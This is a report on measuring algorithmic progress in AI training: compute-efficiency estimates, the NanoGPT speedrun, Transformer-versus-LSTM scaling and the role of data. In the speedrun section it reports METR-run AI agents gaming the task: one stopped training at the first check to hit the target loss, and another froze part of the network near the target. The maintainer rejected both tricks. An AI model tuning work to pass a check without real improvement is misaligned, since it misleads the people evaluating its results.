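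The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies two of these values, one for compute and one for data, so a lack of either can limit accuracy. For AlexNet it gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to the actual accuracy of 63%.

Each year of better methods adds 0.159 to c, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. After resampling their data to allow for noise, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that compute requirements halve every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 4 to 25 months, or from an eightfold to a 1.4-fold reduction a year.

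The formula gives better methods the same multiplier at every scale, so it can't show whether they save more in larger training runs. The estimated rate does depend on the accuracy target, though:

| Accuracy target | Halving time | Equivalent yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 250,000-fold |

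By the fitted formula, the methods of 2012 could never exceed about 86% accuracy with AlexNet's training images, because σ(d) was only 0.86. The gain is undefined for targets above that ceiling and can be almost arbitrarily large for targets just below it, so the 250,000-fold figure doesn't mean that methods improved that much in a year. Hernandez and Brown's target was AlexNet's own accuracy, which is comparatively easy to reach. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is one reason Hernandez and Brown found a slower rate.

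### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most direct evidence on small-scale progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Its rules, given in Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, require contestants to train a neural network to a loss of at most 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors. At a loss of 3.28, the network is about as uncertain of the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. The network can use about 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) per token, the same number as in the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019.

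The contest started from a 45-minute training program that Karpathy had written to reproduce that model. Its record has fallen as follows:

| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 |

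Wang (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Recursive set the June record. On a separate track that counts training steps instead of time, Prime Intellect's AI agents needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

Training sped up 15-fold in the first eight months, but only a further 2.3-fold in the next 17, or about 1.8-fold a year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025. The early speedup came mostly from applying existing ideas. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Contestants invented the main idea in only one of the first 20 records, but in a third of the later ones. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas for 3.0-fold and new inventions for 1.6-fold.

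Progress has shown little sign of running out since the early rush of improvements. A later study by METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, both when the record was near three minutes and when it was near a minute and a half. The estimate is rough because it rests on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's guesses based on the code. One of the contestants said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

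The 35-fold speedup in two years overstates the long-run rate, because the contest started with a training recipe largely from 2019. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) spreads the gain over the seven years since then and finds that the compute needed fell 1.6-fold a year. Adding better training data, which the contest doesn't allow, would raise this to roughly 2.2-fold.

Karpathy's figures for the largest GPT-2, quoted by Willison (2026), imply a similar rate. The model cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better one for $73, a 600-fold drop. Gundlach estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 11. That leaves a factor of about 55 for everything else, or 1.8-fold a year.

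### Fewer operations or faster execution

Contestants can save time by using fewer arithmetic operations or by making the processors do the same operations faster. The number of operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Since the rules limit the parameters, contestants save operations mainly by training on less text. Early in the contest, they cut the text from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, which reduced the compute from about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 5 × 10¹⁷.

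Changes that reduce the number of operations include:

- Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text)
- skip connections, which carry information past several layers of the network
- shorter attention windows, which limit how far back each token looks for context

Changes that speed up execution include:

- 8-bit arithmetic in the layer that produces the predictions
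- faster software libraries for attention
- better coordination between the eight processors

Some changes do both. For example, adopting the FlexAttention software library cut training time by about 30% and made it easier to restrict attention to the most useful tokens.

Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the number of operations behind each record, and found that faster execution contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup over the whole contest. Nearly all the rest of the speedup came from using fewer operations. However, Karpathy's 2024 program already ran efficiently, so contestants had little left to gain from execution. Execution gains were larger before the contest, and they are included in Parker Whitfill's estimate, cited by METR, of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since 2019. Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that execution gains eventually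 reach a limit.

The record of May 2026 shows how the two kinds of saving can conflict. In a transformer, the type of network used here, attention lets each token draw information from earlier ones. Part of what attention passes on merely repeats what the network already has about the current token. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, and two classmates added a "gate" that removes some of this repetition and learns how much to remove. They timed it on their own development machine:

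| Version | Scheduled steps | Time | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 seconds | 3.2794 |
| Fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 seconds | 3.2832 (too high) |
| Fewer steps, with the gate | 1,410 | 79.85 seconds | 3.2787 |

The gate made each step about 1.4% slower, but the network learned more per step, so it finished in 30 fewer steps. The team had tried about two dozen other ideas, and most made things worse.

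### Gains at other scales

The speedrun's changes seem to speed up training by a nearly constant factor over a modest range of model sizes. Gundlach compared models with 124 million, 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters and found similar speedups, slightly larger for the smallest. None of the changes has a benefit that clearly depends strongly on scale. This is consistent with small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which could explain less than 100-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in language-model efficiency.

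At least one discovery from the contest works in far larger models. Contestants introduced Muon in the third record, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, later used it. A useful method can therefore come from training runs that last only minutes. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects some of the other changes will not scale.

The small scale also makes it hard to find methods that need longer runs. Several optimizers that djdumpling tested rely on slowly changing averages, which need more than 1,500 steps to settle, and the entire run is shorter than that. djdumpling suspects that some of these methods would work in the contest's larger track, but a group that could only train for 80 seconds would discard them.

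Contestants can also tune a program to the target without improving it in general. METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each in computing and model fees to improve on the 78th record. The best two achieved real speedups of 1% to 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer judged that only about half of this came from changes worth adopting. One agent stopped training at the first check that reached the target loss of 3.28. Another froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both tricks save time on this task, but the maintainer called them too brittle to accept.

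### Catch-up and frontier progress

The measurements so far concern catch-up, which means reproducing an old capability with less compute. Frontier progress, the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods, is harder to measure because it depends on how much compute old methods would need to match the newest models. Nobody has trained a model with old methods using that much compute, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs.

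In terms of f(C), catch-up measures the gain at the compute of a past model, while frontier progress measures the gain at the much larger compute the old method would need to match today's frontier. The two rates are equal if better methods save the same factor at every scale, and frontier progress is faster if the savings grow with scale. Catch-up can also benefit from other people's work on the frontier, which raises its rate.

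### An estimate from 38 benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best predict the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

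They then separated the effects of methods and compute with a second formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparisons between models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

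The answer depends heavily on which family of models supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If extra compute helps little, better methods must explain more of the improvement, so a low k produces a high rate. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for Llama 3.1 and are suspicious of that result. Estimating k from all models together gives only a 2.7-fold reduction a year. That figure is probably too low, because later models use both more compute and better methods, so some of the benefit of better methods is counted as a benefit of compute.

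The second formula uses the same k for old and new models, so it can't detect methods that save a larger share of compute at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Testing for such methods would require leading models trained at very different scales, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough of them.

As a check, they looked directly for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute. The compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, depending on the capability level, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered this method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

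### Catch-up at 16-fold to 60-fold a year

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, makes this direct method the main one. Its author took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, the author listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to show how fast the minimum fell. These are six of the results:

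| Score reached | Models on the line | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median across all scores is 16-fold. A weighted average of the logarithms that excludes scores of 50 or more gives 57-fold, the source of the "60×" in the title. The author's overall estimate for catch-up is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

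Without the 30,000-fold figure, which extrapolates from less than seven months of data, the average falls from 57-fold to 25-fold. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. The author acknowledges that efficiency did not improve that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the line remains very steep.

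The lower rows have a different problem. The data leave out weaker models that came before GPT-4, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is also the starting point for scores of 5, 10 and 15. An earlier model probably reached some of these scores with less compute, which would make the later fall in compute smaller.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Ho's co-authors, raised further objections in the comments. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before answering, so they use less compute in training but more each time they run. Shah still agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress, and predicted that the compute needed to reach one capability level would fall about 13-fold over the year to September 2026.

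In one comparison from the catch-up analysis, a newer model took less compute to train but cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the benchmarks, while the older model generated only 8.5 million. At the prices the author considered most representative, the newer model cost about $38 to test and the older one $3.40.

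### Help from larger models

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²⁴ to train a small one that learns from it. A catch-up estimate counts only the 10²⁴, although the small model would have been much worse without the large one. The 60-fold analysis includes such models on the grounds that developers will normally be able to learn from existing systems. This is reasonable for predicting how soon a capability will require little compute, but misleading for predicting what would happen without large models.

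Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled. Including them changed the estimate only slightly, from sixfold to fivefold a year. Distillation may still be important, because companies often don't disclose it, and some of the remaining models may also have learned from larger ones.

Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Large models can write or select that data, so its quality may depend on earlier spending. Some apparent gains from better data are also specific to the test. With about a tenth as much training text, Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage. His text came from selected educational web pages, which may have resembled the test more closely. GPT-2's developers had also wasted compute by training on the same text many times.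 Gundlach guesses that better data alone accounts for a factor of two to four.

Developers who are catching up also know that the target is achievable, and often roughly how someone achieved it. They can skip approaches that the first developer tried and abandoned.

The speedrun avoids some of these problems because every contestant uses the same training text. But contestants still borrow ideas from people who train large models. One late record-setting entry added a shortcut for recognizing pairs of neighboring tokens, partly inspired by work at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Imported and adapted ideas together account for about 20-fold of the 31-fold speedup that METR analyzed.

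Ho and colleagues also estimate that, with training compute held constant, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The best models have improved by 0.55 units a year. But the 0.3 estimate holds constant only the compute for each model's final training run. It doesn't adjust for the increasingly large models developers could learn from over the same years, or for their growing compute for experiments.

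## Language models from the LSTM to the Transformer

Experiments on very small models account for less than 100-fold of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language-model efficiency over about a decade. Most of the rest may come from the Transformer, introduced in 2017, whose advantage over the older LSTM seems to grow with the size of the training run.

If so, much of the measured progress came from applying more compute to an existing design. But the evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the largest figures come from extrapolating those results over about five orders of magnitude.

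### The 22,000-fold estimate

Anson Ho and eight co-authors produced the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with a known size, amount of training data and loss on standard texts, and kept at most three from each paper. Then they fitted this formula:

loss = A / (p × N)^0.068 + B / (q × D)^0.040

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The multipliers p and q represent better methods and grow by a fixed percentage each year. In the best fit, p rises by 6% a year and q about 2.5-fold. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two savings multiply to about 2.6-fold a year. After resampling their data, Ho's team estimated that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between p and q is unreliable, but the estimate of their combined effect is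 more stable.

The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a similar rate, pooled from the ten best-fitting formulas, from 2014 to 2023. Ho's team called this extrapolation naive. No comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warned that some newer methods might save little compute in small training runs.

They also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, so that gains can depend on scale. These predicted left-out models about as well as the formula with fixed exponents. Better methods and larger training runs arrived together, so the historical record can't show whether the gains depended on scale.

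### Whitfill's objection

Inferring progress from past models has a further problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. The formula assumes that everyone has equally good methods in any given year.

Suppose a company with unusually good methods uses only a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat its rivals, while a rival with worse methods makes up for them with more data. The two models end up with similar losses, so the formula understates how much extra data helps. Better methods then appear responsible for more of the improvement over the years than they were, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too high. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate is too low.

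Whitfill simulated a negative and a positive correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data, using the real dataset sizes and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% with a correlation of −0.5 and 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but 0.04 in the historical fit. Based on this difference, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the historical fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The correction applies to the growth rate, so a 2.5-fold yearly gain in data efficiency would shrink to about 10% a year. But the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho's team attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. Ho later called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in a piece for Epoch AI.

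A newer study of 809 models, described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale alone. The study controls for lasting differences between developers, but a developer may still give its best recipes the most compute, so some of the effect attributed to scale may come from better recipes.

### Removing components one at a time

In an experiment, researchers choose the scale, so this bias can't arise. Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components, one at a time, with older versions. They measured the compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

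| Modern component | Older alternative | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | rescaling them after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Marking word positions by rotation | marking them with sine waves | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | other common schedules | under 1.05-fold |

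Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the older components at once: the rescaling, positions, layer function and schedule. If the separate gains had multiplied, it would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. One old part in a modern network can do more harm than a complete set of old parts that work well together. Over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

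The combined figures also depend on how the researchers read their results. They took 1.33 and 7.9 from lines fitted across model sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9.

Three other kinds of improvement were hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They used a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. These bring the total to 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

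### Why the Transformer's advantage can grow

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes text one token at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can access the earlier tokens directly, and during training it processes all the tokens of a passage at once.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. After subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove, they fitted a power law to each family, where C is training compute in FLOP:

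- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer has the larger multiplier, but its loss falls faster as compute grows.

The speedup f follows from setting the two losses equal. If the LSTM uses compute C, the Transformer needs only C / f:

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × (C / f)^(−0.093)

Solving for f gives:

f = C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) / 4,200 = C^0.28 / 4,200

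A hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies f by 100^0.28, or about 3.6. On the fitted line, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3, so the 3.6-fold increase agrees with the rise in f from 7.9 to 29.

For a real Transformer, we know the compute budget, and its gain over the LSTM grows as that budget to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

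The Retro Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, and changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the newer components as constant-factor gains. If the small difference between the two exponents is real, though, the gain from these components would nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

### Balancing model size and data

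A developer can use a fixed amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model Hoffmann's group trained.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this change from Hoffmann's formula for loss:

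loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. Here are the two recommendations for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to model size | Loss due to limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 |

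Kaplan's rule gives a model that is large but short of data. A developer following the Chinchilla rule could reach the same total loss with 3.7 times less compute. The gain is very different at other budgets:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching rules |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

This gain depends on size differently from the Transformer's. It shrinks to zero near 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the two rules happen to agree, then grows as they diverge, so a comparison at that budget alone would show no benefit from switching. At very large budgets the gain approaches a power of compute, about C^0.51, because the shortage of data dominates the loss under Kaplan's rule.

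These figures assume that developers followed the 2020 advice exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unknown whether they did. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on about 780 billion tokens. With the same compute, Kaplan's rule as written here would call for 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens. By the same loss formula, following the rule exactly would have taken about 26 times as much compute as necessary, while PaLM's actual mix took less than 4 times as much. The figure for PaLM's actual mix is close to the fourfold gain that Ho's team calculated separately for models of its size.

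### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that their trend for notable models gives for 2023:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

"Everything else" is roughly the 1.33-fold gain measured for the newer components multiplied by the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks. The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

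These figures come from the current version of the paper. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes an earlier version, which extended to the larger budgets of 2025 and put the share at 91%.

The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the gap. The true gap may be larger, because they compare the two figures over 2012 to 2023, but Ho's team calculated theirs for 2014 to 2023. At the 2.83-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues quote for the earlier estimate, eleven years would bring a gain of about 93,000-fold, or 28 times their total.

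The two papers also disagree about the Transformer. At 2017 budgets, the experimental lines put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues call this slightly larger than a 60-fold estimate they attribute to Ho's team, but that figure (61-fold) comes from an earlier translation experiment that Ho's paper cites. Ho's team's own estimate is 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

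The low estimate may result from the formula. Ho's team assumed that switching to a Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If the real advantage grew with compute, and compute grew every year, the extra gain would show up in the formula as a yearly improvement in methods.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Suppose developers had invented mixture-of-experts Transformers and then stopped looking for better methods, but kept increasing their training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year. Relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, it would stay at 2. In this illustration, the gain over LSTMs starts at 1,000:

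| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns correctly describe the same models. The third column rises because LSTMs would be an increasingly poor choice as budgets grow. Nobody was going to use an LSTM for those larger training runs, so developers gain nothing from the increase.

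The example works only if mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every scale, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's summary adds that comparisons understate the gain unless each type of network gets its own best balance of parameters and data. If these objections are right, the last column should rise too. The measured rate would still depend on the reference algorithm, and even more of past progress would depend on scale.

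### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because on the fitted line an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The 2023 budget is more than 10,000 times larger still.

Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25%, keeping the lines fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. It depended much less on the assumed minimum loss of 1.9.

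The small LSTMs may also be a poor guide to large ones. Every model has a table with a row of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In the largest LSTM, with 384 numbers per row, this table accounts for 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for processing the text. In the largest Transformer, the table accounts for less than half of the parameters. Its share would shrink in bigger models of either type, which could change the slopes. Such tables have affected scaling results before. Leaving them out of the parameter count was one reason Kaplan's rule failed at large scale.

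It is also unclear whether the LSTMs were as good as they could be. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network, and they used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tested. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. However, training only on passages of 128 tokens may have favored the LSTMs, because Transformers probably gain more from long passages.

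Other evidence on scaling exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but several other studies found that a network's design hardly affects the exponent.

In the Epoch AI post, Ho finds the explanation plausible but unproven. Ho objects to the length of the extrapolation and notes that dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Models also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

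The experiments also test only a few methods. They leave out changes that make long passages practical to process or keep very large training runs stable. These changes may matter more than their effect on compute per unit of loss suggests. The experiments exclude training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning. Forethought suspects that gains from this later training depend on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before rewards can reinforce that success, but it knows of no conclusive measurements.

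### A second set of experiments

Jack Sanderson and four co-authors tested a similar idea in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, with models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They sorted methods in advance into those that should help at every scale and those that should help mainly at large scale. The second group included sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the calculations. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains:

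| Method | Expected to help | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | at every scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positions | at every scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with faster attention software | at every scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | at large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | at large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The gains that were supposed to be independent of scale fell sharply in the larger model, and the combined gain fell by about half, though Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their two categories. If the gains kept shrinking as models grew, these methods would contribute little to large models. Part of the drop may reflect unfinished training, because all the runs stopped after 50,000 steps and the larger model needs roughly 600,000.

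The gains reported in the last two rows, 0.93 and 0.96, also conflict with the paper's own definition. In the larger model, both types of attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version did in the same number of steps, so their gains should be at least 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how these methods scale.

For the Transformer, Sanderson and colleagues relied on translation results from the original 2017 paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match a competing system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ to match a group of models that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain. The larger Transformer showed the greater gain, but the two were compared with different systems, so these results can't establish a trend.

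### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so they could not measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested that effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo 2. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

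With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text alone gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and the newest recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two, so these improvements also overlap when measured in compute, although Patel and Han found that the two changes' effects on test scores mostly added up.

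Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did much worse than models trained on web text like GPT-2's, perhaps because so little of the Pile resembles the test questions. The ranking depends on the test, and would probably be different for a test of programming. Ho's team measured loss on fixed texts, which may show a smaller benefit from better training data, and their formula can't separate better data from better use of the same data.

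Gains from better data may also shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can still learn from worse text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a large budget would have to repeat many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helped when compute was low but hurt when it was high enough. A 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP therefore can't simply be added to an estimate for 10²² FLOP.

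Recipes may have the opposite bias. Many of the changes since 2019 keep large training runs from breaking down, which is rarely a problem at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han think these changes were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable.

### Progress with compute held fixed

All these experiments showed some progress at a fixed budget, though much less than 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of faster chips.

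Forethought makes a similar comparison with figures from the earlier version of the paper. With compute rising as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which a developer can make only once. A company that already used Transformers in 2018 and never increased its compute would have seen much slower progress from the methods in the paper.

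Better data and later training could have helped such a company more. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho puts the gain at two- to fivefold a year. This is real progress at a fixed compute budget for one model, though distillation may account for part of it.

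## Whether finding better AI methods takes more computing

A method that helps mainly in huge training runs can still be discovered through small experiments. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A typical notable training run in 2023 used about 300 times as much.

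Newer methods have come from much larger experiments, but it is unclear whether researchers needed that much computing or used it because they had it. Economists have tried to estimate whether extra research labor, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of computing, but the same data suggest that it easily could under one formula and that it could not at all under another.

### Hanson's puzzle

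In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson asked on the blog Overcoming Bias why algorithms and hardware seemed to improve at similar rates. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and Hanson could think of no other widely useful product that had improved nearly as fast. Yet the growth rate for algorithms seemed to be well within a factor of two of the rate for hardware. Hanson quoted these examples:

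| Problem | Years | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithm growth rate ÷ hardware growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning (linear programming) | 15 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 1.5 |
| Sparse systems of linear equations | 25 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.5 |
| Motion of many bodies under mutual attraction | 30 | 10 million | 10 billion | 1.4 |

Hanson also quoted a draft of Grace's survey, which attributed about half of the progress in chess and Go programs to hardware.

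The similarity seemed odd because huge companies design chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms, each for its own kind of problem. Hanson considered several possible shared causes, such as better software tools, and found one explanation that roughly fit what he had heard from the field. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on slow computers, so faster machines let researchers try more of them.

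The coincidence now looks weaker than it did in 2013. People had picked some of the examples because software had improved so much. Sherry and Thompson later surveyed algorithms and found no typical rate of improvement, because rates differed so much between algorithm families and problem sizes.

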